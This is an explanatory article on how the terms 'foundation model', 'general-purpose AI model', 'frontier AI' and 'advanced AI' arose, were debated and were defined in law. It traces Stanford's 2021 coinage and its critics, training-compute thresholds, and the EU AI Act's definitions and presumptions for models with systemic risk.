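# "Foundation model", "frontier AI", "general-purpose AI" and "advanced AI": the dispute over what to call the most capable AI models in law and policy

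## The four names and what a legal definition has to do

"Foundation model", "general-purpose AI model", "frontier AI" and "advanced AI" are four names for the broadly capable AI models that write text and computer code, answer questions and make images, such as those behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Researchers at Stanford University coined "foundation model" in 2021, and since then governments in Europe, Britain and the United States have chosen among the names, defined them and sometimes dropped them. People often treat the four as synonyms in conversation, but when a law uses one, its definition of the term determines which companies have to test their models, report accidents or publish safety plans.

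*Concepts in advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), a review for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for highly capable AI. It sorts them by whether they describe the form of the technology, the technical route to it, its effects on society, or the critical and sometimes dangerous things it might be able to do. "Foundation model" falls under form. "Frontier model" appears in two groups because some writers define it by the computing power used to train it and others by what the finished model can do.

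### Models, systems and training compute

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes it as numeric values, called parameters, in a particular arrangement, called the architecture. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters a little each time, until the model does well at a task such as predicting the next word of a text.

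A developer has to build a system around a model before customers can ask it questions. Under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text that opens the European Union's main AI law, a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sharper line. It defines a model as the trained parameters and the architecture, and a system as one or more models, an interface that receives inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. The standing instructions that a company writes for its chatbot therefore belong to the system, since they are not parameters. ChatGPT is a system that ran on the model GPT-3.5 in early 2023.

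The line between model and system matters because it can determine who is held responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court held the system's developer at fault because the system's components had drawn the material out of the underlying model. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5, and lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. The data may still have been embedded in the model, which the disclosures did not change.

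"Foundation model" and "general-purpose AI model" refer to models, but "frontier AI" often covers systems too. The report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses it for models at the frontier of capability and for the agents and robots that developers build on them.

Several definitions in legislation depend on how much computation went into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers typically use for fractions and very large values. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole of training. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training when they wrote, which can perform 312 trillion operations per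 second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would require about 53,000 of these chips running for a week, or about 4,000 running for three months. A run of 10^26 FLOP would require ten times as many chips for the same length of time.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Commission, for instance, considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images. Thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are meant for much larger models. The biggest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which synthesises the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI.

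In 2024, Heim and Koessler found no standard method for counting the compute used to develop a model. They would include only the main training run, known as pre-training, partly because the research linking compute to performance concerns that run, and partly because many developers keep adjusting a finished model, which would require repeated measurement. Another recital of the EU AI Act, which they quote, also includes later adjustments ("fine-tuning") and the production of synthetic training data. A model near a threshold could therefore fall above or below it, depending on the method.

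### How the names overlap

| Name | What it stresses | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Role in the supply chain | A model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks |
| General-purpose AI model | Breadth | A model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks |
| Frontier AI | Position relative to other models | The most capable general-purpose models at a given time |
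| Advanced AI | Level of ability | Highly capable AI systems, usually without a precise definition |

All four names can apply to the same model. The differences of emphasis in the first three rows follow Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Schuett treats a frontier model as a special type of general-purpose model and finds "general-purpose AI" and "foundation model" close to synonymous in practice. The main difference is that "foundation model" directs attention to what other companies build on top of the model.

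On this account, frontier models are a small subset of general-purpose models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) takes the same view and states explicitly that a general-purpose model need not be a frontier model, because "general-purpose" refers to the range of tasks a model can do and "frontier" to its ability compared with its contemporaries. For example, a cheap model that drafts emails, translates and summarises passably well is general-purpose but far less capable than frontier models.

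The nesting holds only if everyone uses the same definitions. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines foundation models as general-purpose models designed for adaptation, which makes them a subset of general-purpose models rather than the same set. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* includes specialised domains in its definition of frontier AI. A model that led the world in protein design and could do nothing else would be frontier AI by that definition but not by Schuett's.

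"Frontier" also has the most competing definitions of the four names. Maas found three approaches. Some writers set an amount of training compute, for example 10^26 FLOP. Others define frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. A third group defines them by abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. These approaches can classify the same model differently, since a company might use 10^26 FLOP to train a mediocre one. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (November 2026) lists versions of all three, along with the view that "frontier AI" is hype, and concludes that the term still lacks an agreed definition.

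"Advanced AI" is even looser. Maas records two definitions. One covers highly capable, general-purpose systems, which would include many now on sale. The other covers systems substantially more capable and dangerous than existing ones, so it excludes every system now on sale.

### From conversation to statute

Maas observes that people define a technology to build it, study it or regulate it. Developers and researchers can tolerate some vagueness. Two researchers who disagree about whether a mid-sized model belongs to the frontier can each explain what they mean and carry on, but a company that faces a fine cannot settle the matter that way. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the effects of legal uncertainty. Some companies will do more than the law requires, out of caution, while others will miss an obligation and be punished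 for it. The public pays for the extra enforcement and litigation and gets less protection.

If a legislature leaves the term undefined, the courts have to supply a meaning, and in many jurisdictions they start from the ordinary one. Maas warns that the ordinary meaning of "frontier AI" may differ from what specialists mean by it. A definitions section removes that problem but can mislead readers without legal training. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a defined term in a statute stands for a longer phrase printed elsewhere, which these readers tend to miss. A legislature is free to define "frontier model" to include models that nobody in the industry would place at the frontier.

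Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, derives six requirements for a legal definition from European and American law and from good drafting practice. One is precision, which follows from the principle of legal certainty in the EU and from a doctrine against vague laws in the United States. The Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". Non-experts should also be able to understand the definition, at least in principle, and officials and courts should be able to apply it with little effort, using information they would normally have. Finally, it should be flexible enough to outlast the next technical advance.

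Schuett's remaining two requirements are that a definition be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive. It is over-inclusive if it covers cases that the rule's purpose does not require it to cover, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that the purpose does require. One definition can have both faults. If a law defined AI as machines that achieve goals, it would cover harmless game-playing programs but leave out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because such a car does not achieve its goal. The names in the table can cause the same problem. If a legislature wanted to stop AI from helping people make biological weapons and applied its rule to every general-purpose model, the rule would burden developers whose models are too weak to help, and would miss a specialised model trained on biological data.

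Maas adds another test from the literature, clarity beforehand, which means that a developer should be able to tell whether the rule will apply before releasing a model, and ideally before building it. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it can test the model's abilities only once there is a model to test, and it can count users only after release. A definition based on ability can therefore support conditions on release, but it is hard to apply to the training itself.

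A regulator also has to prove that a model meets the definition. Heim and Koessler note that outside parties, such as the companies that rent out computing power, can verify how much of it a developer used without disclosing the developer's trade secrets. A model's ability is harder to prove, and its risk is even harder. Researchers usually measure ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks or questions, but good benchmarks are notoriously difficult to make for models that do so many different things.

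This is why legislators resort to proxies, which are easily measured stand-ins for what a rule is really about. Compute stands in for capability, and capability stands in for risk. Evidence for the first link comes from scaling laws, statistical regularities by which models trained with more compute make smaller errors, which tend to go with greater ability. The second link rests on the argument that a more capable model can do more damage in the wrong hands and that more people will come to rely on it. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but still call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would use a threshold as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and would generally base the safeguards a developer must adopt on tests of the model. The threshold is hard to set even for a filter, since a low one catches too many models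 and a high one too few.

Maas calls a mismatch between a proxy and its purpose "governance misspecification", and one of his examples comes from arms control. The drafters of the Outer Space Treaty in the 1960s wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, so they banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

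### Relative and fixed definitions

A relative definition compares a model with the best models of the day. A fixed definition names a property or number that stays the same until someone formally changes it. Article 3 of the EU AI Act uses both kinds. A general-purpose AI model must be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, whatever other models can do. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

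Suppose a company releases a model called Heron in 2030. Training it took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and it scores 80 out of 100 on a test that everyone accepts, the best result so far. One country defines a frontier model as any model within five points of the current best score. Its neighbour defines a frontier model as any model whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP. Heron is a frontier model in both countries. In 2031 a rival releases a model that scores 92. Heron has not changed, but it is now twelve points behind, so it is no longer a frontier model in the first country, although it still is in the second.

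Later that year, a small firm with a better training method builds a model that scores 90 points using only 6 × 10^25 FLOP. It counts as a frontier model in the first country but not in the second.

A definition can be fixed without using compute. "Able to guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent" is fixed because whether a model meets it does not depend on how good its rivals are. A fixed definition can still be amended. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier 2023) explains that in American federal law, Congress usually defines the key term to limit an agency's authority, and the agency then writes regulations concrete enough to tell companies whether they are covered. Both can amend their definitions, but the agency can usually do so faster, so how long a number like 10^26 stays in force depends a good deal on which of them set it.

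## Stanford's choice of "foundation model" in 2021

In March 2021 an informal group of students, faculty and researchers at Stanford University began meeting to discuss a kind of AI model that had come to dominate much of their field in about two years. By August they had named these "foundation models", and had a new Center for Research on Foundation Models and a 212-page report with more than 100 authors. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues) defined a foundation model as any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that developers can adapt to "a wide range of downstream tasks".

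Self-supervision means that the training exercises come automatically from the data, so nobody has to label anything. Google's language model BERT, for example, learned by filling in missing words in sentences such as "I like ___ sprouts". A downstream task is whatever someone later wants the trained model to do, such as summarising documents. Developers can adapt the model to it by fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on relevant examples. They could often adapt GPT-3, the OpenAI model that had attracted the most attention by 2021, with only a written description of the task.

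Bommasani and colleagues conceded that the technology was not new, since neural networks and self-supervised learning had existed for decades. The change was in how people used it. Percy Liang, the computer scientist who directs the center, told Axios in *AI's shaky foundations* (2021) that until recently anyone who needed machine translation had built a translation model. By 2021 almost all the best language-processing models were adaptations of a handful of others, such as BERT and T5. Bommasani and colleagues saw this as the latest step in a process they called homogenisation. From the 1990s many applications could share a learning algorithm, and from about 2010 they could share an architecture. Now they shared the model itself, so they also inherited its faults.

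### Picking the name

The group wanted a term that would convey this change to people outside machine learning. According to Bommasani and Liang's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (October 2021), it first considered the terms already in use and found something wrong with each. The table combines the reasons given there with those in the August report.

| Term | Why the group rejected it |
|---|---|
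| Language model, large language model | Too narrow, because the class also includes models of images, proteins and other data |
| Self-supervised model | Too specific to the training objective |
| Pretrained model | Suggests that everything noteworthy happens after pretraining |
| General-purpose model, multi-purpose model | Conveys the range of tasks but not that the model is unfinished and needs adapting |
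| Task-agnostic model | Describes the manner of training but not what it means for applications |

The group also felt that most existing terms failed to convey how carefully developers should build such models. It invented names including "base model", "broadbase model", "inframodel", "platform model", "polymodel", "pluripotent model" and "universal model". It chose "foundation model" after several weeks of debate and a tournament between the candidates, in which everyone at the center had a say. Bommasani and Liang admit that the winner was not everybody's favourite.

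The term compares these models to the foundation of a building, which comes first, is not much use until someone builds on it, and supports everything above it. "A foundation of a house is not a house", Liang told Tech Monitor in November 2021. Bommasani and colleagues also wrote in the August report that they meant the word to connote stability, safety and security, and this reason caused more trouble. They did not claim that existing models had these qualities, and wrote that they could not tell whether the foundation was trustworthy. Liang called it "shaky" on the day of the launch.

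The Stanford researchers chose "foundation" over "foundational". They thought "foundational" implied that the models supplied fundamental principles, as a foundational text might. "Foundation" only describes what the model is for, and people readily speak of shaky foundations, whereas "shaky and foundational" sounds odd. "Foundation model" is also an ordinary compound of two nouns, like "language model".

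The distinction between "foundation" and "foundational" was too fine to last outside the center. Axios wrote about "foundational AI systems" in its launch-day story. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, attributed "foundational" to Stanford and attacked the word for the implications the center had tried to avoid.

### Whether the models are a foundation

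The center held a two-day workshop the week after the launch, and much of the argument there was about the name. Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the audience that the models were "castles in the air" without any foundations. In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, Marcus and Davis quoted his remark with approval.

Malik was milder in writing. His *Response on "Foundation Models"* (Malik 2021) says that he likes the idea of training big generic models and then fine-tuning them, which his own group had done with images in 2014. He objects to the suggestion that such models could be the basis for all AI research, as earlier researchers had claimed of logic, expert systems and deep learning, though he allows that Stanford may not have meant anything so strong. He doubts the suggestion because of the embodiment hypothesis, which holds that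 intelligence develops through perceiving and acting in an environment. A language model learns from text and has no contact with the things the text is about. Malik calls this a lack of grounding, and it is why he described the models as castles in the air.

The objection that language models lack grounding concerns the technology, and better technology might resolve it. The objection that "foundation" promises too much is a separate one about the word. Someone could think the models superb and still find the name misleading, or think them poor and accept the name as an accurate description of how companies use them.

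The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis conflate the two, but their argument about the word "foundation" starts from its everyday meaning. A programmer can write a word processor because the hardware and operating system store and retrieve files with almost perfect reliability. Marcus and Davis argue that a foundation for AI should be similarly dependable. It should absorb new information, reason reliably from one point to another and extract the meaning of a text. They list seven requirements, including a running record of events in the world, common sense about time, space and causality, and some capacity to reason about human values.

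The models of the time did badly by that standard. When Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, it continued that the person drinks it and is now dead. BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird". Marcus and Davis asked why the Stanford group had picked such a grand name when it admitted that it did not fully understand the quality of the foundation.

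Bommasani and Liang replied that "foundation" describes a model's role in relation to the applications built on it, and that they neither claimed nor believed that these models alone were the foundation of AI. They agreed with Malik that grounding mattered and pointed to models that already had some, such as CLIP, which had learned from images paired with text, and MERLOT, which had learned from YouTube videos with transcripts.

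This answers Malik's complaint, because he attacked a claim that Stanford disowned. It answers Marcus and Davis less fully, because the group chose "foundation" partly for its connotations of stability, and readers who don't know that the group called its foundations shaky will naturally take the word as praise.

Most of the evidence about the technology is now out of date. Marcus and Davis doubted that a foundation model could convert 1,256 Indian rupees into Danish kroner, because such models were bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to consult a database. In 2026 ordinary chatbots look up the exchange rate and calculate the answer, and many of them accept pictures and speech as well as text. Mark Gubrud, the physicist who coined the term "artificial general intelligence", puts current models at roughly a high human level in command of language and general knowledge. Transformer's *The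 two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle* (2026) also quotes him as saying that they still have major deficiencies, though these are "falling fast".

Given that progress, Malik's remark that language models had shown their power only in "narrow" settings no longer holds, and neither does Marcus and Davis's claim that the models had had only a modest practical effect outside a few uses such as translation and web search. The progress does not settle whether a system can understand language without a body, which is partly a philosophical question. It also has not made the models as dependable as an operating system, and dependability was the core of Marcus and Davis's argument about the word.

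### Inevitability, other research and the clean slate

Other critics worried less about what the models could do than about how the name would affect people who heard it. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech whom Marcus and Davis quote, called the name a brilliant PR stunt because it "presupposes them as inevitable to any future in AI". Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, asked on Twitter whether "Don't" was a possible answer, and whether industry would listen if academia and government gave it (Tech Brew, *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*). She had a point about the agenda, since the invitation published by Stanford CRFM (2021) listed ten questions, including how academia, industry and government could productively collaborate on developing the models, but none about whether anyone should develop them.

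Bommasani and Liang answered that the current trajectory was not inevitable and that they had founded the center to change it, for instance by ending indiscriminate data collection and widening access to the models. The August report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, comes closer to answering Bender in a passage headed "When not to build". It argues that technology is not a force like gravity and that developers can decline to build a model. It also considers the familiar excuse that someone else would build the model anyway, and probably worse. That excuse overlooks personal integrity, but it has some force, because a company that goes ahead with a dubious model puts pressure on its competitors to follow. Refusal therefore has to be partly collective, and AI had no equivalent of medicine's professional oaths and review boards to organise it.

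So Stanford did allow for the answer "don't", at least for particular models and uses. Riedl's complaint about the word "foundation" is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that the models can't be removed once other things are built on them, and "large language model" does not. The group forecast correctly that commercial AI would build on a small number of large models, but that doesn't show the outcome was unavoidable in 2021. A name that made it sound unavoidable may have helped a little to bring it about.

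Bender also complained about competition for attention and money, tweeting that language models and the overpromises that went with them "suck the oxygen out of the room" for all other kinds of research. Taken alone, that is an objection to the technology and its promoters, and it would apply under any name. Marcus and Davis connected it to Stanford's initiative, arguing that when a university of that standing puts so much weight behind one approach, the whole field takes note. They pointed out that the programs that had beaten human champions at Jeopardy!, Go and poker were all highly specialised. Davis told Tech Monitor that it had become hard to publish a paper that was not based on a language model. Malik, who had worked in AI for more than forty years, thought the field habitually over-invests in its current paradigm. He thought it made sense for Google or Microsoft to bet on language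 models but wanted universities to spread their efforts. Blodgett and Madaio (2021) warned in *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* that money spent on tools built on these models would divert attention from other educational technology, and from the question of whether schools needed more technology at all.

Bommasani and Liang replied that attention to foundation models need not displace other work. Members of the center also pursued unrelated research, and even research that contradicted the approach, and some remained sceptical of the models. Foundation models might also help rival methods. Programs that reason with explicit causes and probabilities often have to search through many possible explanations, and a foundation model could quickly propose promising ones. This shows that the approaches are compatible, but the critics were worried about grants, jobs and journal space,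 which are limited regardless. Neither side offered evidence that the name, rather than the models' success, had shifted any funding.

The last objection was that the name gave criticised technology a fresh start. Timnit Gebru had lost her job as co-leader of Google's AI ethics team in December 2020, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. The paper came out in March 2021, the month in which the Stanford group began to meet. The group introduced its new name for these models five months later, and Tech Brew reported that some people saw it as an attempt to give them "a clean slate of sorts". Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute said that anyone searching for "foundation model" would not find the history that included Gebru's departure. Margaret Mitchell, who had led the Google team with Gebru, complained in 2022 that Stanford was still pushing its own term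 for what everyone else reasonably called "base models". The AI Now Institute called the timing of the new name "notably fortuitous", although it wrongly dated the coinage to early 2022.

Bommasani and Liang came closer to accepting this objection than any other. They acknowledged that the new term might play down or even erase relevant history and criticism. They thought the remedy was to keep the new term but continue to acknowledge that history, since "large language model" would still be wrong for a model trained on proteins. They also argued that the name made the criticism more serious, because a bias matters more in a model that thousands of products depend on.

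There is no direct evidence that Stanford meant to bury the criticism, and some evidence that it did not. The August report cites the disputed paper on its first page of text, Mitchell gave a half-hour talk at the workshop on "Cementing a Foundation of Inequity in AI", and the center published several of the hostile commentaries on its own website. The center's funding is a fair reason for some suspicion, since the 2022 version of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* discloses that it received money from Google and Microsoft, though not directly for the report. Whittaker's point does not depend on anyone's motives, because a search for a new phrase finds pages that use it, and most of the criticism in 2021 did not use the new phrase.

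### What the term offers a regulator

The strongest argument for the term is that it identifies one product in the AI supply chain. Bommasani and colleagues divide the production of an AI application into five stages: people create data, someone selects and cleans it, a developer trains a model on it, a developer adapts the model, and someone releases the result to users. Different organisations can handle different stages. "Foundation model" refers to the model produced in the third stage, before anyone has decided on a particular use for it.

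Suppose a model has learned from old texts to assume that nurses are women. A recruitment firm, a hospital and a school careers service each buy software built on that model. If the law holds only the sellers of the finished software responsible, each seller has to find and correct the bias separately, probably without access to the training data. The model's developer could look for it once, before the sellers built anything. By 2021 developers had used GPT-3 for search engines, games, résumé generators and a Microsoft tool for making apps, according to Tech Monitor. The patent lawyer Bertrand Duflos compared such a model to a city's only harbour, whose owner cannot be free to impose any conditions it likes.

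The Stanford report's chapter on education proposed training models on material such as comments from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and the books in Project Gutenberg, an online library. Blodgett and Madaio objected that feedback on the forum is often poor teaching and drives away novices and women, and that the library is largely in English. A teacher with a tutoring program built on such a model can choose how to use it in class but had no part in choosing the data. Their commentary is almost entirely about the technology, but it shows why a word for the upstream product is useful, because others have made many of the decisions that affect pupils before teachers see the program.

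Bommasani and colleagues recognise that the argument has limits. They describe foundation models as unfinished intermediate objects and think it easier to judge the social effects of a particular system with particular users. A model that can produce abusive text may be tolerable if the application filters the output. To regulate models with no settled use, they suggest that developers should test each model on a representative sample of likely tasks and publish the results, much as manufacturers issue data sheets for metals and plastics.

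Failures are often hard to assign to one stage of the supply chain. *Fragile Foundations* (Washington, 2025), a study for the German think tank Bertelsmann Stiftung, applies the supply-chain argument to charities and public services. One of its examples is a chatbot at Austria's employment agency that steered women towards cooking or nursing and men towards IT. In early 2026 the US health department put a chatbot on its nutrition website, Realfood.gov, that contradicted the department's own dietary advice. Tech Brew's *AI exits fuel doomsday fears* described it as essentially the commercial model Grok with a government logo. The model gave the bad answers, but the department chose it, set it up and presumably could have tested it against the department's guidelines. A term that draws attention to the model's developer is valuable as long as it does not obscure the responsibility of the organisation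 that deploys the model.

Some later writers have kept the emphasis on a model's place upstream of the systems built on it. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) adopts Stanford's definition as an umbrella that also covers frontier models, and deliberately focuses on upstream models rather than the systems that incorporate them. Burkhardt and Rieder (2024), in *Foundation models are platform models*, prefer "platform model", a name Stanford had considered and rejected.

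Stanford's wording has two large gaps as a legal definition, which is understandable in a text written for researchers. The first is that it sets no lower limit. It doesn't specify how much data counts as "broad" or how many tasks make "a wide range", and even self-supervision is only "generally" required. *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (2025) uses Stanford's criteria to select studies for review, but first had to clarify what diverse data and downstream tasks would mean for medical scans. The education writer Stephen Downes gives the example of a foundation model for airport runways, which developers might adapt to detect cracks or flag maintenance problems. Whether that is a foundation model or a specialised tool with several settings depends on how one reads "broad" and "wide".

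A minimum parameter count would help define "foundation model", but it could exclude models the term was meant to cover. The brain-imaging reviewers mention a 2023 American bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, with a floor of one billion parameters. That floor would exclude BERT, the first example of a foundation model that Bommasani and colleagues give, which had 345 million.

The definition also includes no criterion for danger or for how a model compares with its rivals, so a rule for all foundation models would still cover BERT in 2026, along with the most powerful system on the market. People who want to single out the hazardous models have to add a criterion, as the danger-based definition of frontier AI in *A Frugal AI Framework for India* does. The European Parliament put Stanford's term into its 2023 draft of the AI Act, and California's 2025 law kept it as the broader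 category but added a compute threshold to pick out the largest models.

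## The European Union's move from "foundation model" to "general-purpose AI model"

In the EU, the European Commission proposes a law, the Parliament and the Council (ministers from the national governments) each decide on changes, and the three then negotiate a common text. The Parliament added "foundation model" to the draft AI Act in its changes of June 2023, and negotiators replaced it with "general-purpose AI model" before they finished the text.

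### From intended purpose to general purpose

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no category for models that can do many things. It distinguished between unacceptable, high and limited risks, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. A system's intended purpose largely determined which rules applied to it. A program for ranking job applicants was high-risk, for example, while a spam filter was not. GPT-3 had no intended purpose in this sense. A firm that built a recruitment tool on it would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, but OpenAI would not have had to meet them for the underlying model.

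Slovenia, which chaired the Council's negotiations in late 2021, introduced the term "general purpose AI system" mainly to keep such systems out of the law. Its draft placed the duties on whoever gave the system a regulated purpose. France and the Czech Republic, which held the chair in 2022, moved toward regulating them. The position the Council adopted that December would have required a general purpose AI system that might be put to a high-risk use to meet high-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt later. A provider could avoid this by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions. The definition covered systems the provider intended to perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, translation and answering questions. Read literally, it included a program that could only translate, as long as people could use it in many settings.

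The Council adopted this position six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The Parliament's position of June 2023 added duties for developers of the models underlying such services. It called these models "foundation models" and defined them in words close to Stanford's, as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The Parliament argued that companies building on a model have no control over its development, and that this imbalance of power justified duties for the developer. Those duties, which included reducing foreseeable risks and registering the model in an EU database, applied to all foundation models regardless of capability.

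By October 2023 the negotiators were moving towards tiers, with heavier duties for the most powerful models. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, which the original proposal already covered, and that Europe should not handicap its own developers. Both France and Germany had domestic developers to consider, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. The Parliament's negotiators would not accept a text without binding rules for the most powerful models. On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that kept the tiers, added codes of practice and switched to the term "general-purpose AI". The institutions reached a deal on 8 December. The Council's announcement the next day still referred to "foundation models", but the law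 published in July 2024 uses "general-purpose AI models".

| Text | Term | What the definition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None | The intended purpose of each system |
| Council position, December 2022 | General purpose AI system | Which functions the provider intends the system to perform |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Foundation model | How the developer trained and designed the model, and whether it is adaptable |
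| Final Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI model | What the model can do |

The final text of the EU AI Act doesn't explain why "foundation" disappeared. Recital 97 explains only that the law separates models from systems to provide legal certainty. Most likely, each side kept something it wanted. The Council had used "general purpose" since 2021, and the Parliament had wanted the law to cover the model itself. The three governments got their codes, but as a way for companies to show that they comply with binding duties, not as a replacement for those duties.

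### What the final definitions require

Under Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. This includes models trained with self-supervision on large amounts of data, but models trained in other ways can also qualify. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

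Providers of these models must document them, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists further duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the basic duties unless their model falls into this class. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

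Under Article 51 of the Act, a model belongs to the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model also belongs if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

The definition of high-impact capabilities does not list dangerous abilities, set a test score, or specify how many models count as "the most advanced". A strict reading would cover only the best model and its equals. The Commission reads the definition more loosely, as covering models "amongst" the most advanced.

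Article 51 makes this workable by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the threshold as sufficient but not necessary for classification. Models below the threshold can indeed still be in the class, but "sufficient" is slightly too strong, because the provider of a model above it can rebut the presumption.

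*Annex XIII* lists seven criteria for a Commission decision. Some concern the model itself, including its parameters, its training data, the compute or money spent on training it, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and its access to tools. The others concern how widely it is used. The annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, and it also counts registered end users. The Commission could therefore designate a mediocre model because much of the economy depends on it. Passing 10,000 business users does not put a model in the class automatically, since reach is only one of the criteria.

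### What happens when a model falls behind

The 10^25 threshold is a fixed proxy for high-impact capabilities, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that the level that counts as high-impact should rise as models improve. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

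Suppose a company plans a model called Plover, which will take 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the same amount that *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) estimates for GPT-4. The company has to estimate Plover's training compute before the main training run begins. Because the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, *Article 52* requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks, even though Plover does not exist yet.

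If Plover's rivals are already far better, the company can argue in the same notification that the presumption is wrong. Plover bears the burden of proof and can submit actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so Plover would have a stronger case at 2.2 times the threshold than at 20 times. Promising good safeguards does not help, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control. The extra duties apply until the Commission tells the company that it accepts the argument. After that, the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

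Suppose instead that Plover is among the best models when the company notifies, so the company has no grounds to dispute the presumption. Two years later, thirty models outperform Plover. It no longer matches the most advanced models, so it no longer fits the definition of high-impact capabilities. But the presumption still applies, because it is based on the amount of computation used to train Plover, which hasn't changed.

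The Act gives Plover's developer no clear way to remove the model from the class. Article 52 lets a provider present its arguments "with its notification", and under the guidelines the Commission judges whether a model is among the most advanced at that moment. A provider can request reassessment after six months, but only if the Commission designated the model under the Annex XIII criteria. Plover entered the class through its training compute, so its developer cannot use that procedure. A rival that trained an equally good model two years later could avoid the class by arguing at notification that its model was not among the most advanced. Plover's developer might persuade a court that a presumption must remain open to rebuttal, but the Act does not guarantee this.

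Plover can still do everything it could do two years earlier, and more businesses may have come to depend on it. These are reasons to keep it in the class under the Act's second route, which lets the Commission designate a model for its impact. They are weak reasons under the first route, because Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and Plover's capabilities are no longer high-impact.

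The opposite mismatch affects efficient models. A model that equals the best in the world after only 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training has high-impact capabilities by definition, but is not presumed to have them. According to the guidelines, a provider's duty to notify currently arises only from compute, or from a large modification of a model already in the class. The Commission would have to discover the model and designate it, unless it first adopted benchmarks as an additional trigger. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, February 2026) reported on an internal note in which the Commission prioritised reviewing the compute threshold but set aside work on the systemic-risk criteria, at least for the time being.

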